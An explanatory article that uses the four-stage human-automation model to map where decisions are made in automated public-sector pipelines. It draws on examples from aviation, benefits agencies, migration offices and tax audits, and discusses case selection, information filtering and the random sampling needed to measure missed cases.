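# Locating automation in decision pipelines with the four-stage information-processing model

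## The four stages and where the model comes from

The four-stage model describes how much of each part of a task a machine performs. It comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with equipment. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work behind a decision into information acquisition (gathering the facts), information analysis (working out what they mean), decision selection (choosing what to do) and action implementation (doing it). A machine can do all, some or none of the work at each stage. The model's first users were designers of systems for pilots and air traffic controllers, but it also fits institutions that use software to process people's cases.

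Australia's assessment of older people for home care is one such case. An assessor examines a person's needs with the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital application, and an algorithm sets the level of support. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the responsible department had administered the system unreasonably. Assessors cannot replace the automated result even when they judge it clinically inappropriate, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). In a Change.org petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, the petitioner says their partner has a brain tumour and relies on physiotherapy to keep walking. The partner was at level 3 of 4 under the old scheme, and after reassessment the algorithm assigned level 3 of 8, which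 the petitioner calls a fraction of the earlier support.

Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, reported that a Senate committee wants a law that would let assessors override the algorithm. If Parliament passes it, an assessor will look at the level the algorithm has produced, accept or change it, and sign. The file will show a human decision. But if the assessor accepts the algorithm's level, we still need to ask at which step the decision was made, whether at the signature, the scoring, or the choice of which facts to score. The four-stage model gives us a vocabulary for answering that question.

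### From one scale to four

Parasuraman and colleagues define automation as a device or system that partly or fully performs a function that a human operator once performed or conceivably could. An earlier definition, in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), covered only functions that people had previously performed. The broader definition matters for institutions because it includes software that scores a million records no clerk ever read. Both definitions include partial performance, so automation comes in degrees.

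The best-known scale for grading those degrees predates the model by two decades. It comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which studied how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, with a computer handling part of the job. The scale has ten levels, based on how much of the deciding and acting the computer does. In the National Research Council's printed version, the levels are roughly as follows.

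| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the human |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it selects to do so |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
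| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 1 | Gives no help |

The scale has two weaknesses for locating automation. From level 5 upward, every description mentions execution, so a single number combines how much the computer chooses with how much it carries out. The scale also leaves out how the human gets information, which is the larger weakness. A controller who makes every choice unaided is at level 1, even if a computer selected which aircraft appear on the screen.

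A National Research Council panel that Wickens chaired dealt with both problems by using three scales. It kept the ten levels for decision and action selection, added a separate scale for information, and treated action implementation as either manual or automatic. Two years later, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split the information scale into acquisition and analysis, and described automation at all four stages as a continuum from fully manual to fully automatic. They did not extend the ten level descriptions to the other stages, since these make sense only for choosing and acting.

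The National Research Council panel called its levels qualitative and relative, and said explicitly that it did not intend even a strict ordering, so treating the numbers as measurements would be a mistake. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the published descriptions more seriously than expected.

### What belongs to each stage

Information acquisition covers sensing and registering raw data. In air traffic control, radar does this by scanning the sky without anyone pointing it. At higher levels of automation, the machine also organises the data it collects. Parasuraman and colleagues give the example of electronic flight strips, which hold each flight's details and which software could list in order of handling priority. Software could also highlight an aircraft's label on the radar display to mark a potential problem.

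A priority list therefore belongs to acquisition. It only arranges what the controller will look at, without removing any aircraft. This surprises many people when they first meet the model, because a ranking feels like a judgement.

Filtering is also acquisition, but unlike highlighting, which leaves the raw data visible, it shows the operator selected items and withholds the rest. Much of the model's use in institutions depends on this difference. A controller who distrusts a highlight can look at the unmarked aircraft, but one who distrusts a filter can't see what it withheld and may not know that anything is missing. (The National Research Council used "filtering" for both functions and called the suppression of items "total filtering". The narrower sense from the 2000 paper is more useful.) The panel also listed a related function, information distribution, in which software sends an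 item to some users and suppresses it for others to whom it seems irrelevant.

Information analysis involves inference. At low levels of automation, an algorithm extrapolates, as when a cockpit display projects the future course of a nearby aircraft. At higher levels, the machine combines several variables into a single value or picture. Parasuraman and colleagues cite the converging runway display aid, which means a controller doesn't have to mentally project the approach path of one aircraft onto that of another heading for a converging runway. The National Research Council's example was time to contact, which software computes from the position, heading and velocity of two aircraft and can convert into a priority score.

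Computing the priority score is analysis, but using it to sort the flight strips is acquisition, because the controller takes in the sorted list next. One piece of software can thus do both, and calling it "a ranking tool" doesn't specify how much of each it does.

Decision selection means choosing among possible actions. The paper's examples are expert systems, which prescribe a particular choice when particular conditions hold, such as a new route for a pilot who needs to avoid bad weather. Unlike systems that only analyze information, they must assume, explicitly or implicitly, how good or bad different outcomes would be.

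A small calculation, which is standard decision theory and not from the 2000 paper, makes the point clearer. Suppose software estimates a probability $p$ that two aircraft will conflict. A needless manoeuvre costs $c$, and a missed conflict costs $m$. If those are the only costs, manoeuvring is the better choice when $pm > (1-p)c$, that is, when

$$p > \frac{c}{c+m}$$

If a missed conflict is 99 times as bad as a needless manoeuvre, the controller should act at any probability above 1 percent. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. An estimate of 5 percent therefore calls for action in the first case but not the second, even though the prediction is the same. Better data can improve $p$, but somebody has to choose $c$ and $m$. Software that recommends an action includes that choice, even if nobody wrote it down.

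Action implementation means carrying out the choice, and automation at this stage replaces the operator's hand or voice. In air traffic control, for example, once a controller decides to hand off an aircraft to the next sector of airspace, a single key press completes the transfer. Parasuraman and colleagues also give the example of a photocopier, whose user can sort pages by hand or let the machine sort, collate and staple them.

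### One system, four levels

Each stage has its own level of automation, so a system is described by a stage profile, a set of four levels, rather than a single level. One example in the original paper is a missile defence system with high automation of acquisition, analysis and decision selection, but low automation of action implementation, because a person controls the firing. Someone who looked only at the last stage would call the system human-controlled and miss the high automation of the other three.

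For air traffic control, the authors went further and recommended upper limits. The profile looks like this.

| Stage | Example in air traffic control | Recommended upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Radar, priority lists, highlighting | High, if reliable |
| Information analysis | Predicted paths, conflict warnings | High, if reliable |
| Decision selection | Proposed solution to a conflict | High where risk is low; otherwise, suggest one option (level 4) |
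| Action implementation | Handoff, transmission of an instruction | Moderate, if a highly automated choice carries risk |

The limits follow from the model's criteria. Parasuraman and colleagues judge a design first by its effects on human performance: mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. Reliability and the consequences of decisions and actions come second. The profile therefore does not rank the stages by difficulty. Even if software were fully able to choose a manoeuvre, they would limit it to suggesting one if the controller had to step in when it failed. They cite experiments in which unreliable advice did more harm than unreliable information, and they want a person to execute risky choices so that there is a last chance to reconsider.

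The National Research Council had reached nearly the same position, recommending that automation of uncertain and risky tasks stop at suggesting a preferred option. It considered a handoff to another controller predictable and low-risk, but an instruction to an aircraft less certain, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly. The same control room can therefore have different profiles for different tasks, so a profile is of little use unless it states which task it describes.

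The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, based its 2024 classification of AI systems on the four stages in the 2000 paper, but it gives each system a single level. Support for acquisition or analysis is level 1A, support for decision-making is level 1B, and systems that choose and act automatically start at level 2. A system with several functions takes the highest level that any of them reaches, and EASA warns applicants against splitting a system into small functions when they classify it. This method suits a regulator who must decide how much evidence to demand, but it is wrong for finding out where a decision was made, because that requires examining each function separately.

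SESAR JU's *Automation roadmap*, from the partnership that coordinates the modernisation of European air traffic management, also uses single levels, but on a shorter scale than the ten-level one. It puts European air traffic management at level 0 by 2030 and level 2 by 2035. At level 2, software proposes an optimal solution, and a human evaluates it, improves it if necessary and makes the final decision. This is close to the limit that Parasuraman and colleagues set for risky tasks. The plan for 2045 exceeds that limit because the system would run autonomously in certain phases of flight while a human supervises.

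### A simplification, by its authors' own account

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens took the four stages from a simple account of human thought, in which people sense, perceive, decide and respond. They call it a "gross simplification" and add that in most tasks the stages depend on one another and overlap in time. For example, a controller who suspects a conflict looks again at the radar, so analysis drives acquisition. The sorted flight strips above are an example of this in software. They wanted a structure that designers could use, rather than a settled theory of how the mind works, and EASA's adoption of it a quarter of a century later is decent evidence that they succeeded.

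Because the stages overlap, an institution's decision process won't necessarily go through them in order. A score may determine which documents an official requests, for example, and those documents may change the score. Each stage is a kind of work that can occur several times before a case ends.

### From a console to an institution

In its original setting, the model has one operator, who sees the display, makes the choice and usually learns within minutes whether it was a good one. In an institution, many people share those roles. A vendor builds the score, a manager sets the threshold at which cases are treated differently, and a caseworker who has met neither signs the letter. The ten-level scale refers to "the human", but in an office it is not obvious who that is. At level 7, for example, the computer acts and then informs the human. If a benefits agency's software stops a payment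 and writes to the claimant, it has informed a human who cannot reverse that action.

The number of cases also matters. A controller is responsible for every aircraft in the sector, but a fraud investigator or a recruiter may open only a small share of incoming files, so software can keep a whole case from human view, not just one item within it. This kind of case selection works like filtering but has larger consequences. EASA's classification gives the end user full authority wherever software supports only acquisition or analysis. That is plausible in a cockpit, where the pilot has other instruments, a radio and a window, but a reviewer whose only view of an applicant is the file on the screen has authority only over what the software put there. EASA has become more guarded. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) reserves its new level 0 for acquisition and analysis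 with no link to decision-making, and states that simply placing a human in the loop "is not enough".

Institutional decisions also have subjects, who have no counterpart at the console. Controllers, pilots and passengers disagree about delays, but they all want the aircraft to stay apart. In an institution, the two kinds of error usually fall on different people, since a wrong refusal hurts the applicant and a wrong approval costs whoever pays. The quantities $c$ and $m$ in the calculation above then reflect how much weight each party's losses get. Institutional errors are also harder to see. Two aircraft that come too close show up on the radar, but a wrongful refusal may never be recorded as a mistake if the applicant does not appeal.

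The descriptive half of the model applies well to this setting, but the authors' upper limits do not necessarily apply, since they are based on what keeps a controller alert and able to recover from a failure. In the Australian case, the assessor still does part of the acquisition, while the algorithm does the analysis and the decision selection. Decision selection is automated at a level above 6 because the assessor has no veto. The override that the Senate committee wants would nominally lower that level to 5 or 6. The level in practice would depend on how freely assessors could use the override and what they could see besides the algorithm's answer.

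## How to draw a decision pipeline and assign each step to a stage

A stage profile describes a single task, so an analyst needs to list an institution's tasks before assigning any levels. That list is the decision pipeline, the sequence of human and machine steps that takes a case from intake to outcome. The best way to draw one is to follow a case, because procedure manuals and organisation charts describe what staff do and tend to leave out the cases that never reach staff.

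The pipeline starts at intake, which may come before the institution's first record of a case. If an online form requires a bank account number, people without an account drop out before the institution has any record of them. Every step the case then goes through gets its own row, including transfers. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) defines process automation as giving a machine at least one task or link between two tasks. By that definition, software that only passes files from one clerk to another is automation, so an arrow between two boxes on a flow chart also needs its own row.

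The next step is to mark each point where the pipeline drops a whole case, a piece of information or an option. For example, a duplicate check may close a case, a summary screen may omit a letter, or a menu may let the clerk refuse or refer a claim but not pay it.

The diagram should record, for every step, who or what acts, what the next person sees, and what happens if nobody acts. It should be specific about who acts because, as Binns (2019) points out in *Explaining algorithms and automation*, an early automated step may determine which official assesses a case. A human then decides every case, but the software has influenced how good that decision is likely to be. What happens if nobody acts is the easiest to forget, because a claim that waits in a queue indefinitely looks the same on a flow chart as one that becomes a refusal after a month.

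The analyst should assign each step a stage and a level only after drawing the pipeline. The stage depends on whether the step involves gathering information, making inferences, choosing an action or carrying it out. A step that involves two of these gets two labels. The ten-level scale can be used for decision selection. For the other stages, the evidence usually supports little more precision than "none", "partial" or "full".

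### An invented benefits pipeline

Suppose a housing benefits agency receives 10,000 claims. The agency and all its numbers are invented.

| Step | Claims | Who or what acts | What the next person sees | If nobody acts | Stage and level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Close claims that lack a document | 10,000 in, 600 closed | Software | Only the 9,400 complete claims | Claim closes after 14 days | Decision selection and action implementation, full |
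| 2. Fetch tax and rent records | 9,400 | Software | Records attached to the claim | Step runs anyway | Information acquisition, full |
| 3. Compute a risk score from 0 to 100 | 9,400 | Software | The score | Step runs anyway | Information analysis, full |
| 4. Split claims at a score of 70 | 8,460 to payment, 940 to officers | Software, at a threshold a manager chose | Officers see only the 940 | Step runs anyway | Information acquisition or decision selection, full |
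| 5. Pay the low-scoring claims | 8,460 | Software | Nothing | Payment goes out | Action implementation, full |
| 6. Build the officer's screen | 940 | Software | Score and its three main causes, but not the claimant's statement | Step runs anyway | Information acquisition, full |
| 7. Pay or refuse | 940 in: officers pay 560 and refuse 240, 140 lapse | Officer | The outcome | Software refuses the claim after 28 days | Decision selection, level 6 |
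| 8. Send the payment or the refusal letter | 560 payments, 380 refusals | Software | Claimant sees the result | Payment or letter goes out | Action implementation, full |

Of the 980 claimants who get nothing, an officer refuses only 240, about a quarter. Software closes 600 claims at step 1, and another 140 expire at step 7. If the agency records the closed claims as "incomplete" and the expired ones as "unverified", it can truthfully say that an officer signs every fraud refusal.

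Step 7 also shows why the default matters. The software refuses a claim unless an officer stops the refusal within 28 days, so the step is at level 6, which gives people a limited time to veto. This level applies to all 940 claims, including the 800 that officers reached in time. An analyst who only watched officers at work would see them choosing freely and wrongly put the step at level 1 or 2.

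### Pipelines inside pipelines

Step 4 is an early step towards a refusal, but for the claimant it is also a decision in itself, because an investigation delays payment by up to 28 days. This applies even if the officer finds nothing wrong, as happened to 560 people here.

That decision, whether to investigate the claim or pay it now, has four stages of its own. Fetching the records is acquisition, scoring is analysis, applying the threshold is decision selection, and moving the claim into the officers' queue is action implementation. Software does all four, so the investigation pipeline has no person at any stage, even though it sits inside a refusal pipeline that has a person at its decision stage.

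Nearly every step involves some choice, so the nesting could go on forever without a rule for when to draw an inner pipeline. A workable rule is to draw one when a step chooses between ways of treating someone, and that person would care about the choice even if the final outcome stayed the same.

A British marriage-screening tool meets this test. To look for sham marriages, the Home Office began using software in 2019 to sort couples who registered to marry into red and green groups. According to *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024), a high-risk rating led to interviews, house visits or a delay of up to seventy days. Even couples who satisfied the investigators could therefore lose time or privacy. Assigning a claim to one of two equally skilled and equally busy officers fails the test, so it needs only a row in the outer table.

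Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, draw a chain from automated analysis to a score to a human's final decision, and label all three "Decision?". Courts have their own tests for which of these legally counts as a decision. When mapping a pipeline, an analyst can treat more than one of them as a decision, provided the map states what is decided at each step.

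### Five complications

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, restricts significant decisions that software makes alone. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) asked how Article 22 applies to processes with several stages and found five complications. Each is a legal problem that also shows something the four-stage model leaves out. The examples below are invented.

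| Complication | Example | What it adds to the four stages |
|---|---|---|
| Human input is adequate in general, but some people get none | Officers examine 800 claims, and nobody examines the 600 that software closed | A separate profile for each group of cases |
| The location of the decision is ambiguous | A refusal might date from the score, the threshold or the officer's signature | The name of the decision, written at the top of the pipeline |
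| Significance could mean possible effects or actual ones | The score could have delayed 9,400 claims and did delay 940 | Two counts per step: people it could affect and people it did |
| Upstream automation forecloses later outcomes | A recruiter may hire anyone on a shortlist, but not the applicant whom software left off it | A list of the outcomes still possible after each step |
| Attention to the final step hides the earlier ones | An auditor interviews officers about refusals and never asks who chose 70 | A row for every step before the signature |

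Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for the legal review journal Jotwell in 2022, thought the last of these was perhaps the most significant, because earlier automated decisions shape the choices open to whoever makes the final one. Foreclosure is probably worse for someone drawing a pipeline. Drawing the earlier steps corrects inattention to them, but a recruiter can't choose an applicant who isn't on the list, however carefully they review it.

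Handling subgroups requires the biggest change to the model, which gives each task only one profile. An agency that pays most claims automatically and examines the rest by hand has at least two profiles for what it calls one process.

### Triage, suspicion and evidence

The four stages classify what software does, but not how officials use the result. Palmiotto classifies that use in a taxonomy of automated systems in European migration and asylum offices, based on a survey by the researcher Derya Ozkul. The taxonomy has three categories besides decisions that software makes alone.

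Automated triage sorts cases for internal handling. After Brexit, Britain's scheme for resident EU citizens received more than 7.2 million applications by March 2023, and software assigned them to caseworkers by skill and experience, with more complex cases going to more senior officers. The European Commission considers such systems low-risk because an official who gets an unsuitable case can pass it on. Palmiotto is more concerned and compares them to hospital triage, where a patient given the wrong colour code may wait too long. In the four-stage model, triage belongs to information acquisition, but it also determines which person receives the case, which the model does not cover.

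Automated suspicion marks people for further investigation, as in the marriage-screening tool. The Home Office also called that tool triage, but Palmiotto objects that the word diverts attention from what happens to the couple. In addition to the stages, automated suspicion involves a consequence for the person, and so usually a second pipeline. Palmiotto treats the choice to investigate as an officer's decision, "at least formally". But if they investigate every couple in the red group, the software performs decision selection in the investigation pipeline, even if the manual gives officers discretion.

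Automated evidence is an output that officials use to prove a fact. Germany's migration office runs recordings of asylum seekers through dialect software, which produces a result for the case file, such as 60 percent Levantine Arabic and 20 percent Gulf Arabic. In Canada, a tribunal revoked the refugee status of two sisters, Asha Ali Barre and Alia Musa Hosh, after concluding, mainly from a photo comparison made with facial recognition software, that they were Kenyan and not Somali. A percentage used to sort a queue and a percentage used to discredit a witness are both information analysis, but the map should distinguish them. For evidence, the analyst should also record which fact the output is supposed to prove and whether the person can see and challenge it.

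One system can belong to several of these categories. The Home Office kept its marriage risk assessments available to caseworkers who later considered applications for permanent residence, so an assessment that first expressed a suspicion could later be used as evidence. A drawing can show this as an arrow from the first pipeline to the second, which may run years later.

### When two analysts disagree

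The stage a step belongs to depends on which decision you are analyzing. Suppose two careful analysts label step 4 of the benefits pipeline. One calls it information acquisition because it filters which claims an officer will look at, and filtering belongs to acquisition. The other calls it decision selection because it chooses between paying and investigating. Step 4 is acquisition for the decision to refuse a claim, but decision selection for the decision to investigate it. Most of the disagreement disappears once the analysts write the name of the decision above the pipeline.

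If it doesn't, they can try moving the threshold from 70 to 80 without changing any scores. Claimants who scored 75 now get their money at once, although the predictions are the same, so setting the threshold is decision selection. If the score were a probability in percent, a threshold of 70 would imply that a needless investigation is about 2.3 times as bad as a missed false claim. The manager may never have made that judgment, and may have picked 70 because the officers could handle roughly 900 claims, but the threshold still determines who waits.

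Analysts can also disagree about step 6, but for a different reason. Picking the three main causes of a score looks like analysis, while leaving out the claimant's statement is filtering. Both analysts are right about the same decision, so splitting the row in two resolves the dispute.

Analysts may also disagree about a fact. An analyst who has read the manual puts step 7 at level 1, and one who has read the case logs puts it at level 6. A stage profile describes a system as people use it, so the level should come from the logs. If there are no logs, the entry should be "unknown", with a note of which record would settle it.

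### The objection that work does not come in stages

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues think the whole approach is mistaken. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, they object that most methods for combining people and machines use levels of autonomy both to judge the machine and to assign tasks. They focus instead on interdependence, meaning how each party's work relies on the other's.

Suppose an officer doubts a score, phones the claimant, adds a missing rent receipt and runs the score again. Neither the officer nor the software could have reached the result alone, but a table with one level of automation per row doesn't show that.

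Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, similarly objects that a single scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control, although a well-designed device can have plenty of both. Surgical robots, for example, let surgeons make more precise incisions. He therefore rates automation and human control separately. He also argues that the four stages merely refine the old levels and still imply that full automation is the goal. This criticism seems unfair to the 2000 paper, which recommended stopping short of full automation for risky choices, but his case for separate ratings doesn't depend on it.

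Defenders of the levels have mostly answered a different question, whether levels predict how well people perform. Wickens (2017) argued in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others would address some of the concerns about its usefulness in design. He and his co-authors rely on a meta-analysis of 18 studies, which found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but that when the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it did worse. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

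Jamieson and Skraaning, who doubt that levels of automation are much use to designers, then reported a nuclear power plant simulation in which the predicted harm did not appear. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not tested the prediction, because a valve in the plant had failed rather than the software helping the operators. That is a good answer to the experiment, but they also conceded that their 18 studies lacked real operators in complex workplaces and that the question remains open there. Vu and colleagues have the same doubt about offices, since so much of the research concerns hands-on control tasks, often in emergencies.

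Most of this dispute doesn't affect the mapping procedure, which doesn't require predicting how alert an officer will be. Canellas and Haga (2020) quote Sheridan as saying that levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation". In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, a review of the debate, Kaber (2019) reported that Cummings, a critic of levels, sees no use for them in design beyond classifying systems, which is all a pipeline map uses them for. A profile alone is therefore not enough to conclude that officers are complacent or to decide who is to blame. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists the failure to identify responsibility among the standard criticisms of levels.

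Interdependence is the more serious objection for mapping. Where work loops back to an earlier step, the analyst should draw an arrow to that step. For example, if officers' findings help train next year's risk score, an arrow should run from step 7 to step 3. Those findings don't cover the 8,460 claims that officers never opened.

Shneiderman's two dimensions suggest adding a column for who can change each step's result and how. Suppose officers can recover a mistaken payment, but nobody in the agency can reopen a claim the software closed as incomplete. Steps 1 and 5 are both fully automated, so they would look equally safe without this column.

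## How to find decisions made by case selection and information filtering

In the hypothetical housing benefits agency, software kept 8,460 complete claims away from officers (case selection) and left the claimant's statement off the screen for the other 940 (information filtering).

A reviewer is the person who examines a case after a machine step and can change the outcome. Even a diligent reviewer can't correct either problem from the file alone. An auditor who interviews the officers or rereads their files has the same limitation, and needs evidence from outside the files.

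### What the reviewers' numbers leave out

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims in a year, and 200 of them are wrongful, meaning the claimant isn't entitled to the money. A tool flags 500 claims for officers, who find that 120 are wrongful. The agency pays the other 9,500 automatically. Assume that officers correctly judge every claim they open.

| | Wrongful | Rightful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
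| Flagged, and an officer checks | 120 | 380 | 500 |
| Not flagged, and paid unseen | 80 | 9,420 | 9,500 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The officers see only the top row. From it they can calculate the tool's precision, the share of flagged claims that are wrongful, which is 24 percent. They can't calculate its recall, the share of all wrongful claims that it flags. Recall is 60 percent here, but calculating it requires knowing about the 80 wrongful claims that nobody opened. If the tool had missed 800 wrongful claims instead of 80, the officers would still have seen the same claims.

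Agencies often report a third number, which is how much better the tool does than picking claims at random. Here a flagged claim is 12 times as likely to be wrongful as a random one (24 percent against 2 percent). This multiple is called lift, and it has a simple relation to recall:

$$\text{recall} = \text{lift} \times \text{share of cases flagged}$$

In the example, the tool has a lift of 12 and flags 5 percent of claims, so it catches 60 percent of the wrongful ones. A tool with the same lift that flagged only 1 percent of claims would catch 12 percent of the wrongful ones. To work out how much a tool misses, a reader needs both its lift and the share of claims it flags.

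Complaints won't reveal the misses either, since people who receive money by mistake rarely report it. But when unselected cases are rejected, as when software drops job applicants before a recruiter sees them, the people wrongly rejected have a reason to complain if they find out what happened.

### How many unselected cases to check

The agency can find out about the 80 missed claims by having officers check a random sample of the 9,500. Only about 1 claim in 119 was missed, so the sample has to be fairly large. The exact size depends on what the agency wants to know.

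| Purpose | Unflagged claims to check |
|---|---|
| A 95 percent chance of finding at least one missed claim | About 350 |
| An estimate of the number missed, to within 40 either way | About 1,500 |
| An estimate to within 20 either way | About 4,100 |

A sample of 350 claims that the tool did not flag would typically include three wrongful ones. Finding them would prove that the tool misses some wrongful claims, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the total missed would run from about 17 to about 240. A usable estimate requires three times as many checks as the tool generates, which probably explains why agencies are reluctant. An agency could complete those checks in a year by reviewing thirty claims a week.

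Finding no errors in a small sample shows very little. If an auditor checks 50 unflagged claims and finds them all in order, up to about 6 percent of the unflagged claims, or some 550, could still have problems.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses national sampling to measure fraud and error. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), DWP directly measures five or six benefits each year, and 91 percent of its benefit spending in 2025-26 was subject to sampling. From these samples, DWP estimates that overpayments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, fell from 9.7 to 8.5 percent of spending on it. DWP also estimates that claimants received £4.9 billion less than they were eligible for. A fraud-detection tool isn't designed to flag underpaid claimants, so an agency that looked only at flagged cases would miss most of these underpayments.

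### How missed cases distort the next tool

Suppose half of the 10,000 claimants rent privately and half live in social housing, with 100 wrongful claims in each half. The tool flags 400 private tenants and 100 social tenants, and 24 percent of the flagged claims in each group are wrongful. Officers therefore find 96 wrongful claims by private tenants and 24 by social tenants.

If the agency trains next year's tool on these results and counts every unopened claim as rightful, private tenants will appear four times as likely to claim wrongfully, although the true rates are equal. The new tool will flag even more private tenants, officers will find more wrongful claims among them, and the agency's records will seem to confirm the pattern.

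Training only on the 500 investigated claims avoids the false labels, but the tool then learns only from the kinds of claim it already flags. Social tenants made 76 of the 80 missed claims, and neither training method gives the tool a correctly labelled example of a missed claim. Random checks would provide such examples, but a sample of 350 claims would include only about three.

### What reviewers know about the flag

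The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a well-known example of the harm that case selection can do. The tax authority's risk model scored applications, counted the lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor and sent high-scoring applications to officials for manual review. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score, so they could not tell whether the reason was a missing invoice or the applicant's nationality.

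Palmiotto reports that the accusations put thousands of families into debt and led authorities to take more than a thousand children into care. The government resigned in 2021. Part of the harm came from the tax authority's policy of demanding repayment of whole allowances over small errors. The authority used the model to help choose which families would face that policy, and has since stopped using the model.

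DWP also withholds information from its reviewers, but in a way that makes more sense. New Universal Credit claimants who can't wait for their first payment can ask for an advance. A machine learning model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent, and high-risk requests go to an employee, who approves or declines them. In its 2025 fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP explains that this employee doesn't see the risk rating or learn that the model referred the request. DWP also sends reviewers a random sample of low-risk requests to guard against confirmation bias and monitor missed fraud.

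Under this design, reviewers can't notice that a flag was raised for a bad reason, because they don't know the reason. It is still better than the Dutch arrangement, in which officials had enough information to be suspicious but not enough to question whether the suspicion was justified.

The random sample also lets DWP calculate lift, and it found the model 2.9 times as effective at identifying fraudulent requests as random selection. The assessment says the comparison sample combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions", which presumably means that DWP took the same fraction of each group. It can't mean that half the sample was high-risk, because the fraud rate among high-risk requests could then be at most twice the rate in the sample, not 2.9 times.

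If a model with a lift of 2.9 flagged 5 percent of requests, it would catch about 15 percent of the fraudulent ones. Nobody outside DWP can repeat this calculation with the actual share of requests flagged, because DWP withholds the scale of the model's use from its public record of the tool, published in December 2025.

DWP seems unsure how much fraud there is to catch. Its most senior official, Schofield (2025), told MPs in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that it had no formal random enquiry programme to measure the proportion of advance requests that are fraudulent. DWP put fraud and error in advances at between zero and £60 million for 2024-25. Schofield also wrote that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected, which could be a large share of the fraud or a tiny one. He credits DWP's controls as a whole with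 preventing far more indirectly, which is plausible but doesn't show how much the model contributed.

### Who gets selected

DWP's fairness assessment compares how often the model referred each group's requests and how often those referrals proved correct, meaning that the reviewer declined the advance. A ratio of 1 means no difference from the comparison group.

| Group | Comparison group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
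|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

(For people aged 66 and over, the referral ratio was 49.24, but they made up only 0.1 percent of the data.)

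The figures for claimants aged 55 to 65 are the hardest to defend. The model referred them nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and it was right about them much less often. DWP acknowledged that the model was not working as well as expected for some age groups and promised to retrain it, but concluded that there were minimal concerns about discrimination or unfair treatment.

DWP treats a result as good when both ratios are on the same side of 1. This test is too lenient. Couples pass it because both their ratios are below 1, even though referrals of couples were only about a quarter as likely to be correct as referrals of single people.

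Non-UK nationals raise a different problem. The model was about equally accurate for them and for UK nationals, but it can still delay more genuine requests in one group if it refers that group more often. Suppose the model refers 100 of every 10,000 requests from UK nationals, and reviewers approve 70 percent of the referrals in both groups. Then 70 UK nationals with genuine requests have to wait for a check. If the referral rate for non-UK nationals is 2.27 times as high, about 159 of every 10,000 have to wait despite making genuine requests.

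The model could produce this disparity without using nationality, because other details of a claim can correlate with it. In August 2026 the IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain, closed an inquiry into the model. The IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) cites DWP's evidence that nationality, "or similar", is not a risk factor, whereas the Dutch model did use nationality. DWP's evidence doesn't explain the 2.27 figure. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that an earlier internal analysis had already found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

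American tax audits show that what a selection tool looks for can greatly affect who gets audited. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the Internal Revenue Service audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The agency doesn't record race, so it could not have used race directly to select audits, and the researchers had to infer it statistically. Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers.

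The researchers then simulated other ways of choosing which of those claimants to audit. Selecting those who underreported the most tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. Selecting to minimise audits that find nothing tended to raise those rates, as did targeting wrongly claimed credits instead of all underreported tax. Each of these aims sounds reasonable, and choosing between them means deciding which errors matter most.

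The simulations were possible because the agency also audits a random sample of taxpayers. Without that sample, the researchers would have had no information about the people the existing system passed over.

### When only approvals are automatic

Some institutions automate approvals and send only flagged cases to a person. The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will work this way. Once it starts, visitors who don't need a visa will have to apply online for permission to enter 30 European countries, according to Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*.

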